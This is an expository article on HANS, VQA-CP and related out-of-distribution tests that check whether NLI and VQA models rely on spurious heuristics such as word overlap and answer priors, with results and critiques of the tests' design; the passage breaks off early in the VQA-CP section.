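# HANS, VQA-CP and other out-of-distribution tests for models that rely on spurious heuristics

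## Test sets, distribution shift and spurious heuristics

Researchers use the test sets HANS and VQA-CP to check whether a machine-learning model has learned the intended task or relies on a heuristic, a rule that exploits a pattern in the training data and can still do well on an ordinary test. HANS covers natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its sentence pairs target three heuristics, each of which gives the right answer on half of its pairs and the wrong answer on the other half. VQA-CP covers visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image. It divides older data so that the usual answer to a type of question changes between training and testing.

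### What a random split can catch

In an ordinary test, developers collect examples with known answers, shuffle them, train the model on one part and measure how often it answers correctly on the rest. Because the split is random, both parts follow the same distribution, and the score on the held-back part is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy. This test can detect memorisation, because a model that has only stored its training examples will do badly on new ones, but it can't detect a rule that works for the wrong reason if the rule works equally often in both parts.

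*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules sort such pictures correctly: use the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or check the corner. New pictures from the same source have the same arrangement, so accuracy on them can't show which rule the network learned. It had learned the corner rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position.

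Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a simple model of a biased data collector. Suppose there are two labels, and a certain word should appear equally often with each. Whenever the word appears with the label the collector does not expect, the collector discards the example with probability r and draws another. Among the examples that are kept, one containing the word has the expected label with probability 1/(2 − r), which is one half when r is 0, two thirds when r is 0.5, and close to 1 when r is close to 1. This probability does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a larger sample only makes the skew easier for a statistician or a model to detect.

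Exposing such a rule requires test examples drawn differently from the training examples. Accuracy on these is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and the gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy for the same trained model. Geirhos and colleagues wanted OOD tests to become standard practice. Their 2020 article gathered failures from vision, language and reinforcement learning under the name "shortcut learning", where a shortcut is a rule that succeeds on the random split and fails on OOD data. The article gave scattered findings a common vocabulary, but the idea was older. Statisticians and animal psychologists already had their own names for it, and HANS and VQA-CP both predate the article.

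It also set three conditions for a good OOD test: a clear shift in the data, a well-defined intended solution, and difficulty for most current models. Because the last condition selects tests that models fail, results on these tests cannot be used to estimate how often models fail in general, and the tests lose their use as models improve.

### The two tasks and their ordinary datasets

Most models tested on HANS are trained on MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Crowd workers read a premise sentence and wrote three hypotheses: one that had to be true if the premise was true (entailment), one that had to be false (contradiction), and one that could be either true or false (neutral). For example, a development pair labeled contradiction has the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way"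 and the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". The training set has 392,702 pairs, and the development and test sets have 20,000 each, selected randomly from every genre.

Half of those test pairs come from five genres that the training set lacks, such as letters and face-to-face conversation. This is a kind of distribution shift, but it made almost no difference. The strongest model that Williams and colleagues trained scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the new ones. However, a shift tests only for rules that depend on what has changed, and the workers followed the same writing procedure for every genre, so any habit they brought to it was present in both halves.

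*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dataset that is the starting point for work on VQA. It has three questions for each of 204,721 photographs and ten people's answers to each question. A model's answer scores one point if at least three of the ten people gave it, and otherwise a third of a point for each person who did. Workers were told to write questions that require the image, but *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found strong answer priors, meaning that for a given type of question some answers are far more common than others whatever the image shows. "Tennis" was right for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the image scored 87%, because people look at a picture while they write and seldom ask about things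 that are not in it.

Goyal and colleagues responded with VQA v2. For each question, they showed workers 24 similar photographs and asked them to pick one that gave the question a different answer. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reproduces one resulting pair, for the question "Who is wearing glasses?", where the right answer depends on the image. When models trained on the old data were tested on the new data, the best model's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and that of a model that saw only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%.

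The balancing was incomplete, though. Workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the new answer matched the old one. A question-only model trained on VQA v2 itself still reached 43.0%. Any remaining skew is present in both the training and test sets.

### The arithmetic of a gap

How much a heuristic earns on a test depends on the make-up of the test. Call a case agreeing if the heuristic gives the right answer on it and conflicting if it gives the wrong one. Let p be the share of agreeing cases, a the model's accuracy on them and c its accuracy on the conflicting cases. Then

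accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·c.

If a heuristic is right on 90% of test cases (p = 0.9), a model that always follows it scores 90%, with accuracy a = 1 where the heuristic is right and c = 0 where it is wrong. A model that is 90% accurate on both kinds of case (a = c = 0.9) also scores 90%, as do many models with values of a and c in between. More testing on data with the same p won't distinguish these models by overall score.

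| Model | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the heuristic always (a = 1, c = 0) | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Follows it in part (a = 0.95, c = 0.45) | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Equally accurate on both kinds (a = c = 0.9) | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If a and c stay fixed while p changes, the gap is the change in p multiplied by (a − c). Two test sets can therefore give very different gaps for the same model, and the size of a gap means little unless you know how the tester mixed the cases.

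That a and c stay fixed is a strong assumption. Conflicting cases written specially for a test may also have rarer words or odder grammar than those in the original data. If so, c falls for reasons unrelated to the heuristic, and the gap still grows.

### What makes a correlation spurious

A heuristic draws on a spurious correlation, a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the intended task. Researchers do not agree on a definition of the term. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how 287 papers used it. In 44%, a correlation counted as spurious because it does not generalise to new data, in 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% because it does harm, and in 18% because a human would not use it (many papers gave more than one reason). Only 4% used the term in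 its statistical sense, a correlation without a causal link.

The two most common criteria for calling a feature spurious, failure under shift and irrelevance, often pick out the same features, but not always. Bell and Wang point out that the range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon drives both. Changing one would not affect the other, yet a forecaster could rely on the correlation indefinitely. Conversely, the word "amazing" in a film review is surely relevant to whether the review is favourable, but a model that relies on it will fail on "not amazing".

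*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spurious correlations by relevance, so even a perfect correlation is spurious if the task doesn't call for the feature. The same feature can be spurious for one task and relevant for another. Water in the background, for example, is spurious when sorting birds by anatomy but relevant when sorting them by habitat. Gardner and colleagues are much stricter. They argue that no single word should carry information about the label in a language-understanding task, so every such correlation is spurious, even for a word like "amazing".

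Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this treats two different things as one. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the label unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only "pizza" has no causal path to the label, and its correlation with praise is also more likely to fail in other settings. In his toy grammar, a parameter α sets how strongly pizza correlates with praise and sushi with complaint. If the food words always match the food, a rule that predicts praise for "pizza" and complaint for "sushi" is right with probability (1 + α)/2. This is the p in the accuracy formula. It is 0.9 when α = 0.8, 0.5 when α = 0, and 0 when α = −1, where diners have the opposite tastes.

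Failure under shift therefore does not show by itself that a model relies on a spurious heuristic, because someone has to choose the shift. As Bell and Wang note, no function generalises to every possible distribution, and for any rule that ever errs, a tester can assemble a set on which it is always wrong. A low score on such a set counts against a model only if we have already judged that the rule is not the task. This judgement is easy for NLI, because containing the word "nobody" does not make one sentence contradict another. It is harder for VQA. Goyal and colleagues' workers could not find a photograph in which the banana was not yellow, and "yellow" is a sensible guess when the picture is unclear. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend such defaults. They argue that balancing away every correlation in a dataset would also remove common sense and world knowledge, and at the limit would leave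 nothing to learn.

### Partial-input baselines

The first clear warning that NLI scores might be misleading came from models given only the hypothesis, without the premise. These are partial-input baselines, models trained and tested on only part of each example. If such a model predicts the label well, the hypotheses contain cues to the label.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple text classifier only the hypotheses. On SNLI, the older Stanford dataset whose premises are image captions, it reached 67.0%, against 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on genres seen in training and 52.3% on new ones, where the most frequent label gives about 35%. They traced the clues to the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. Workers used a negation or wrote that someone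 was sleeping when they needed a false statement, and replaced "dog" with "animal" when they needed one that had to be true. Some of these habits may come from the instructions. For a premise about two dogs running through a field, the SNLI guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of that label.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural model that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets. It beat always guessing the most frequent label on six of them, scoring 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. They recommended reporting a hypothesis-only score alongside any score on SNLI or MNLI.

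Later work supports the finding. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, December 2025) reports that ELECTRA-Small, a newer small model, trained on SNLI, got 89.4% accuracy with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. Always choosing the majority class would give 33.3%. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always with the label contradiction. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on NLI data written by language models, so crowd workers are not the only source of such clues.

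Román Jaimes argues that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations, but this does not follow, because a model that ignored the spurious clues and read both sentences badly could also score 55%. The hypothesis-only model is a different model from the one under suspicion, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) stress in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, and its success is a fact about the dataset. This point has since become standard. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), on models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, treats it almost as a rule of method. *UNMASK* (2026) builds it into its definitions, which separate the set of attributes that correlate with the label from the possibly smaller set that a trained classifier relies on.

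Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether models that read both sentences rely on the clues in the hypothesis. They called a test example "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if not. The best model that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. With 67% of examples easy (p = 0.67), the accuracy formula gives 86.6% overall, close to the measured 86.5%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The 21-point difference is consistent with that conclusion, but it could also arise because examples without a giveaway word are harder for any reader. The model's 72.7% on the hard part is also far above the hypothesis-only classifier's score there, which is zero by definition.

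A more direct check is to change the premise and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 300 SNLI examples that a partial-input or bag-of-words model had classified correctly and rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. A model trained on full pairs, which scored 91% on the ordinary test, classified between 76% and 90% of the rewritten examples correctly for five of the six kinds of label change. For the sixth, neutral to entailment, it scored only 42%. The title is therefore a little too strong, although the results do rule out a model that uses only the hypothesis.

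Elazar and colleagues automated the idea by replacing the premise with a random one from another example. A model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should then switch to "neutral". Across ten datasets, including MNLI and VQA v2, they found that reliance on one part of the input varied mainly with the dataset. GPT-3's reliance grew as they added more worked examples to the prompt, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test also rose.

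A dataset can contain spurious cues even when partial-input baselines fail on it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis that reveal the label only together. A partial-input model cannot predict the label from the code words, but a full-input model can score 100% from the code words alone. Real data has milder cases. When they gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, though the extra word looks useless to a person.

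The most obvious pattern of this kind is word overlap between the two sentences. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others. With the three labels equally common, a model that answers "entailment" for every such pair will be right on about 96% of those pairs. A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect this rule, because applying it requires both sentences.

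## HANS: sentence pairs built so that three heuristics fail

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set built around word overlap and two special cases of it. In all 30,000 pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of them.

### Three nested heuristics

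The lexical overlap heuristic is the rule "answer 'entailment' whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise", in any order. The subsequence heuristic applies only if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. The constituent heuristic applies only if that stretch is also a complete grammatical unit, meaning a whole branch of the tree diagram that shows how the words of a sentence group into phrases. In these examples from HANS, an arrow separates premise from hypothesis:

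| Heuristic | Agreeing case | Conflicting case |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

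Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence consists of words from the premise, so a hypothesis that fits the constituent heuristic also fits the other two. "The actor slept" fits all three. "The lawyer danced" is a subsequence but not a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs to the phrase "near the lawyer" and the subject of "danced" is the senator. "The lawyer visited the doctors" fits only the lexical overlap heuristic, because it puts the premise's words in a new order.

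Because the three heuristics are nested, a model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will answer "entailment" on every pair in HANS, so failure on all three parts is not evidence of three separate heuristics. A model that follows only the constituent heuristic could still do well on the other two parts.

### Why MNLI would teach them

McCoy and colleagues searched the MNLI training set for pairs to which each heuristic applies. The lexical overlap heuristic gives the right answer on 2,158 pairs and the wrong one on 261. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for subsequences, and 1,004 and 58 for constituents (each category includes the next). So when they apply, the lexical overlap heuristic is right 89% of the time and the other two about 95%.

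Even the 261 exceptions may do little to stop a model from learning the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can keep the first heuristic and still get these right by adding a second, "answer 'contradiction' if a negation has disappeared". The other 128 are pairs such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". McCoy and colleagues thought these were too few to discourage the first heuristic. They conjectured that any crowdsourced NLI dataset would have the same shortage, because workers who need a false or undecided hypothesis seldom write one by rearranging the premise.

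An earlier pilot study supports the point about negation. For *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, McCoy and Linzen (2018) wrote pairs like "The Knights believed the story was awful" and "The Knights believed the story", and kept 88 that crowd workers had judged sensible and not entailed. Five neural networks trained on MNLI got between 3% and 24% of them right, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the correct answers were on premises that contained a negation word. Deleting those words lowered accuracy to between 0% and 3%.

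The counts also show why an ordinary test score can't reveal the problem. Pairs with full overlap make up only 0.6% of MNLI's training set. A model that followed the heuristic on all of them and made no other mistake would be wrong on fewer than one pair in a thousand.

It is less clear that the heuristic comes from these few pairs. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) studied BERT, a language model that Google pre-trained partly by having it predict missing words. Before giving it any NLI training, they had it fill a blank between premise and hypothesis with "yes", "maybe" or "no". It got 57.5% of the agreeing cases in HANS right and 53.1% of the conflicting ones, so it had little leaning either way. After training on 32 examples, it got 98.3% and 3.3% of them right, respectively.

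A random sample that small probably contains no full-overlap pair. BERT may instead have learned that entailed hypotheses tend to share more words with their premises than other hypotheses do, and extended this tendency to full overlap. If so, the count of 2,158 against 261 explains why further training on MNLI doesn't correct the heuristic, but not how it starts. The evidence is only suggestive, because a model with 32 training examples is poor at NLI in general, scoring 47% on MNLI. However, the pattern was the same with 512 examples, when MNLI accuracy was 61%.

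### Building the pairs

McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from templates. Each heuristic has ten templates, five for cases that agree with the heuristic and five for cases that conflict with it, and each template supplies 1,000 pairs. One template pairs the premise "The N1 P the N2 V" with the hypothesis "The N2 V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. Filling the slots gives, for example, "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Some templates have several versions, such as one that attaches the extra phrase to the subject and another that attaches it to the object.

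The researchers kept the three parts of the test separate. In the lexical overlap part, no hypothesis is a subsequence of its premise, and in the subsequence part, no hypothesis is a constituent of its premise. They also reported accuracy on agreeing and conflicting cases separately, which directly gives a and c in the accuracy formula.

Using templates let the researchers control for other clues to the answer. If a test reversed "The student read the book", a model could reject "The book read the student" without looking at the premise, because books don't read. The researchers therefore chose a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject of every verb, or a plausible object of every verb that takes one, which is why the sentences are about people such as lawyers, doctors and senators. The control seems to have worked. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in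 Natural Language Inference* (2021) reports that a model given only the hypothesis scored between 48% and 50% on the three parts, which is what guessing would give.

McCoy and colleagues also restricted the verbs, using only those that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each of the constructions a template needs. For example, recognizing that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer" requires knowing that a whole clause can follow "believed". It would be unfair to expect this of a model whose training data only had the verb with a simple object.

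HANS has two labels where MNLI has three, because some pairs could be labelled either neutral or contradiction. For example, the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" doesn't rule out the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge", which would make the pair neutral, but it suggests that the actor didn't help, which would make it a contradiction. The researchers merged the two labels into "non-entailment" and counted either answer from a model as non-entailment. Results were similar when they merged the labels before training instead. Guessing scores 50% on HANS and about 33% on MNLI, so subtracting one accuracy from the other compares scores on different scales.

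### What four models scored

The researchers chose four models that represent sentences in different ways and trained them on MNLI. DA (Decomposable Attention) matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis and ignores their order. ESIM reads each sentence word by word, in order. SPINN is given a grammatical analysis of each sentence and uses it to combine the words into phrases. BERT relates all the words to one another at once, and it was the only model with large-scale pre-training before its training on MNLI (fine-tuning).

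| Model | MNLI | Agreeing: overlap / subsequence / constituent | Conflicting: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% / 100% / 97% | 1% / 2% / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% / 100% / 99% | 1% / 2% / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% / 96% / 93% | 2% / 6% / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% / 99% / 98% | 16% / 4% / 16% |

Nine of the twelve scores on conflicting cases are below 10%, and none is above 16%. Overall accuracy on HANS, which ranges from 50% for DA to 55% for BERT, does not show this. A model that guessed would have a similar overall accuracy, but it would score about 50% on both agreeing and conflicting cases. BERT scores 29 points lower on HANS overall than on MNLI, and 85 points lower on conflicting cases than on agreeing ones.

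SPINN did best on the conflicting subsequence cases, perhaps because the misleading stretches of words cut across the phrases in its input. It also had the lowest score on agreeing constituent cases, 93%, so part of its advantage on the conflicting cases may come from a weaker general tendency to predict "entailment" rather than from better inference.

BERT averaged 16% accuracy on conflicting lexical overlap cases, but its accuracy varied widely across the five templates. It got 39% right on conjunctions, such as the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor". It got 25% on premises with an extra prepositional phrase and 18% on those with a relative clause. It got 0% on passives and on pairs where the hypothesis only swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

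The 39% is less impressive next to BERT's score on the agreeing conjunctions, where it was right only 77% of the time, its lowest score on any agreeing template. It answered "non-entailment" on 23% of the conjunctions where that was wrong and on 39% of those where it was right, so it barely told them apart. Its behaviour on clauses that follow a linking word looks more like understanding. BERT always inferred "The banker ran" from sentences like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", and it rejected about half of such inferences when the linking word was one like "if" or "unless". But it never rejected the main clause of those sentences, and always concluded from sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" that the lawyer danced.

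Later runs with BERT reproduce the pattern but not the exact figures. In August 2026 *UNMASK* reported 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on conflicting lexical overlap cases, with a spread of almost ten points between runs. Rajaee and colleagues' BERT models scored 84.2% on MNLI and 29.3% on all conflicting cases together. Accuracy on these cases is much less stable than MNLI accuracy, so *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to measure the variation.

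### How people did

Human scores help show whether models score low on HANS only because the test is unreasonable. McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to 95 crowd workers, who averaged 76%, and to three linguists unfamiliar with the project, who averaged 97%. The crowd workers scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the others, so unlike the models, they did not lean towards answering "entailment" overall.

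The 76% comes from the more careful half of the workers. The researchers recruited 200 and discarded everyone who missed any of ten very easy control items, such as a pair of identical sentences. The workers they kept spent 8.9 seconds on each pair, compared with 4.2 for those they discarded.

Some of the constructions do mislead people in the same way as the heuristics. In an experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said that Jerry had played the violin. *Good enough processing*, a review of such research, describes people making the same kind of error with passives, sometimes taking "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog did the biting. HANS has templates for both constructions. The balanced averages rule out a general bias towards "entailment" among the crowd workers, but the workers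 could still have used a heuristic on a few templates and made the opposite error on others.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that HANS is harder for people than MNLI, on which Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, had measured human accuracy at 92%. They are probably right, but the 92% is the accuracy of a majority vote of five workers, each trained on 20 examples, while the 76% on HANS is the average accuracy of individuals. If five people are each right 76% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 91% of the time. Errors on HANS surely cluster on the hard constructions, so voting would help less than that. Williams and colleagues offer a closer comparison, since they found that individual workers' labels on MNLI matched the consensus label 88.7% of the time.

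### The always-entailment confound

Because every HANS pair has full overlap, a model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic gives the same answer to every pair as a model that always answers "entailment". Both score 100% on the agreeing cases and 0% on the conflicting ones. Distinguishing them would require pairs with little overlap, which HANS does not contain.

The MNLI scores show that the four models didn't always answer "entailment". Doing so would get only about a third of MNLI right, and they scored between 67% and 84%. Even if BERT got every entailed pair right, it must also have got about three quarters of the others right, and SPINN nearly half. So the models must have been responding to something that distinguishes HANS pairs from ordinary non-entailed ones.

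The models may not have been responding to overlap itself. A model could instead detect signs of the other two labels, such as negation or new information, and answer "entailment" when there are none. HANS hypotheses contain no negation and no new words, so this model would fail in the same way as one that relies on overlap. McCoy and colleagues say only that the models' behaviour is consistent with the heuristics. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) tested a classifier designed to fit word-overlap bias, which recognised none of the non-entailed pairs in HANS. This confirms that reliance on overlap produces the pattern, though other rules might produce it too.

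Rajaee and colleagues ran a better test by letting the amount of overlap vary. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI, after sorting the pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise:

| Share of words in common | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
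| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

This is much stronger evidence than HANS alone that the answer depends on overlap. The same model that nearly always answered "entailment" at full overlap seldom gave that answer wrongly at low overlap. People wrote these sentences, so the failure at full overlap can't be a product of the HANS templates. The failure is also surprisingly narrow. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs is 83% when one or two words of the hypothesis are missing from the premise, and 13% when none are. This fits the heuristic as McCoy and colleagues defined it equally as well as a model that checks for missing words and answers "entailment" if there are none, because both predict the same answers on these data.

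Non-entailed pairs with full overlap are rare in SNLI, and Rajaee and colleagues warn that the dataset's rare groups contain noisy examples, so some of the model's apparent errors may come from wrong labels.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) make a similar comparison in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* but interpret it differently. Their BERT model got 12.9% of the conflicting cases in HANS right, but 82.5% of the non-entailed MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words came from the premise. They suggest that part of the drop on HANS comes from constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably", rather than from overlap.

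The comparison doesn't establish this, because their MNLI pairs could contain new words and the HANS pairs could not. Rajaee and colleagues report almost the same two figures, 83.0% and 13.3%, within a single dataset, SNLI. Their models did worse on the full-overlap pairs in SNLI than on HANS. BERT got 13.3% of the non-entailed pairs right in SNLI and 29.3% in HANS, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design with more pre-training, got 17.6% and 48.2%. If unusual constructions were the main problem, HANS should have been harder, though label errors in SNLI might explain the difference.

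Joshi and colleagues' other argument is stronger. Overlap is relevant to entailment, whereas a film director's name has no bearing on whether a review is favourable. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The teacher paid the doctor", so a competent reader has to attend to which words the sentences share. The mistake is to treat overlap as sufficient, and HANS tests for it by holding overlap fixed while the label changes. But changing the label requires changing something else, such as word order, and a model may fail because it can't interpret that change.

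### Missing syntactic knowledge

To reject the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors", a model has to work out from the premise who visited whom. A model that can't do this has to rely mostly on the words the two sentences share. Its errors would look the same as those of a model that has the necessary grammar but doesn't use it.

This explanation is certainly part of the answer for DA, which ignores word order. No training data could teach it to distinguish a sentence from the same sentence with subject and object swapped. McCoy and colleagues argue against the explanation for BERT. They cite *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (2019), in which Goldberg hid the verb in sentences like "the game that the guard hates is bad" and checked whether BERT preferred "is" or "are". On Wikipedia sentences with nouns of the opposite number between the subject and its verb, BERT chose the right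 form 97% of the time, and it did just as well with four such nouns as with one. BERT has to identify the subject to do this, yet the same version got 0% on the subject-object swaps after it was fine-tuned on MNLI.

Goldberg tested BERT before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning might have destroyed the knowledge. McCoy and colleagues thought this unlikely, since MNLI is tiny compared with the text used to pretrain BERT. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) later tested this in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read grammatical information off a model's internal states. On a scale from 0 to 100, a probe for the grammatical relations between words scored 95.45 before fine-tuning on MNLI and about half a point less afterwards. A probe for phrase types scored 84.35 before and 2.18 points less afterwards. Replacing BERT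 with an untrained network of the same shape lowered the two scores by 18 and 13 points respectively.

So the information survives fine-tuning, although a probe shows only that a classifier can extract it, not that BERT can use it for inference. Subject-verb agreement is also a limited test, because a model could match "were" to its subject in "The senators were helped by the managers" without representing that the senators received the help. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) found evidence that BERT has usable knowledge of several constructions but perhaps not of passives, which it still got wrong after extra training that helped with other constructions.

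McCoy and colleagues also note that SPINN, trained on the same MNLI pairs as DA and ESIM, did better on the subsequence and constituent cases where the heuristics fail. They infer that MNLI contains some signal against the heuristics, which a model can use if its input makes sentence structure explicit. The improvement is only a few points, though, and the researchers gave SPINN correct grammatical analyses of the HANS sentences. BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS once its training set included similar pairs, which is better evidence that the training data is largely responsible for the failures.

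### The limits of templates and of three chosen heuristics

HANS has 30,000 pairs but only 30 basic constructions. If a model gets 0% on 1,000 passives that differ only in their nouns and verbs, the result is closer to one finding than to 1,000. The average for each heuristic also depends on which five conflicting constructions the researchers chose. They raise this to explain why BERT did worse on subsequences than on constituents, even though the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence one. The subsequence templates may be harder, or BERT may have learned exceptions for some constituents. According to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), subsequences were also the weak point of a far larger model, with 530 billion parameters, which was almost perfect on conflicting lexical overlap cases.

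It is also doubtful what scores on the constituent part measure, because all of its templates depend on the meaning of particular words. "Certainly the artists saw the authors" entails "The artists saw the authors", but "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not, although the two premises have the same grammatical structure. A model that fails here may not know what "probably", "unless" or "or" means, and its failure would then be little evidence of how it uses parse trees.

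HANS sentences also differ from MNLI sentences. The average MNLI premise has 22.3 words, while the HANS templates mostly produce premises of about four to twelve. Williams and colleagues found that only 0.9% of MNLI hypotheses can be made by deleting words from the premise, but every hypothesis in the subsequence part of HANS is made that way. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* attributes its own classifier's poor HANS results to this kind of mismatch. Paired sentences in the classifier's training data often had 20 or 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and shared only one or two, while those in HANS shared all but one or two.

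To check their result outside their own templates, McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on an existing set of comparisons. In one example, a cat is "not more nasty than the dog", and the hypothesis may swap the two animals. The set's vocabulary differs from that of HANS, which has no comparatives. BERT got all of the entailed pairs right, but only 28% of the short non-entailed pairs and 26% of the long ones. Together with the SNLI results, this makes it unlikely that the failure is specific to HANS.

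HANS also can't reveal a heuristic that nobody thought of, because the researchers built its pairs to defeat three rules they expected models to learn. Success on HANS doesn't prove that a model has understood the sentences either. In the pilot study, irrelevant negation words produced most of the networks' few correct answers, which the researchers discovered only by examining the pairs one by one and then removing the negations.

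In Rajaee and colleagues' table, when fewer than a fifth of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, BERT gets 96.7% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 55.5% of the entailed ones. It tends to reject hypotheses that express the premise in different words, such as "People are outside" for "A couple sits in the grass". This reverse heuristic affects a wider range of overlap than the original one. HANS doesn't detect it because every hypothesis there repeats the words of its premise, so a model could score 100% on HANS and still rely on it.

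## VQA-CP: a data split in which the usual answers change

VQA models often answer "how many" questions with "2", "what color" questions with "white" and "is the" questions with "yes", whatever is in the picture. These are the usual answers in the training data, so giving them works as long as they are also the usual answers in the test data. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged existing data so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. They called the new split VQA-CP, for "changing priors", and made VQA-CP v1 from the original VQA dataset and VQA-CP v2 from the balanced VQA v2.

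### Why balancing had not been enough

VQA v2 already paired most questions with a second photograph that has a different answer. Goyal and colleagues found that this raised the entropy of the answers within each question type, a measure of how evenly the answers are mixed, by 56% on average. For example, "baseball" narrowly overtook "tennis" as the most common answer among sports.

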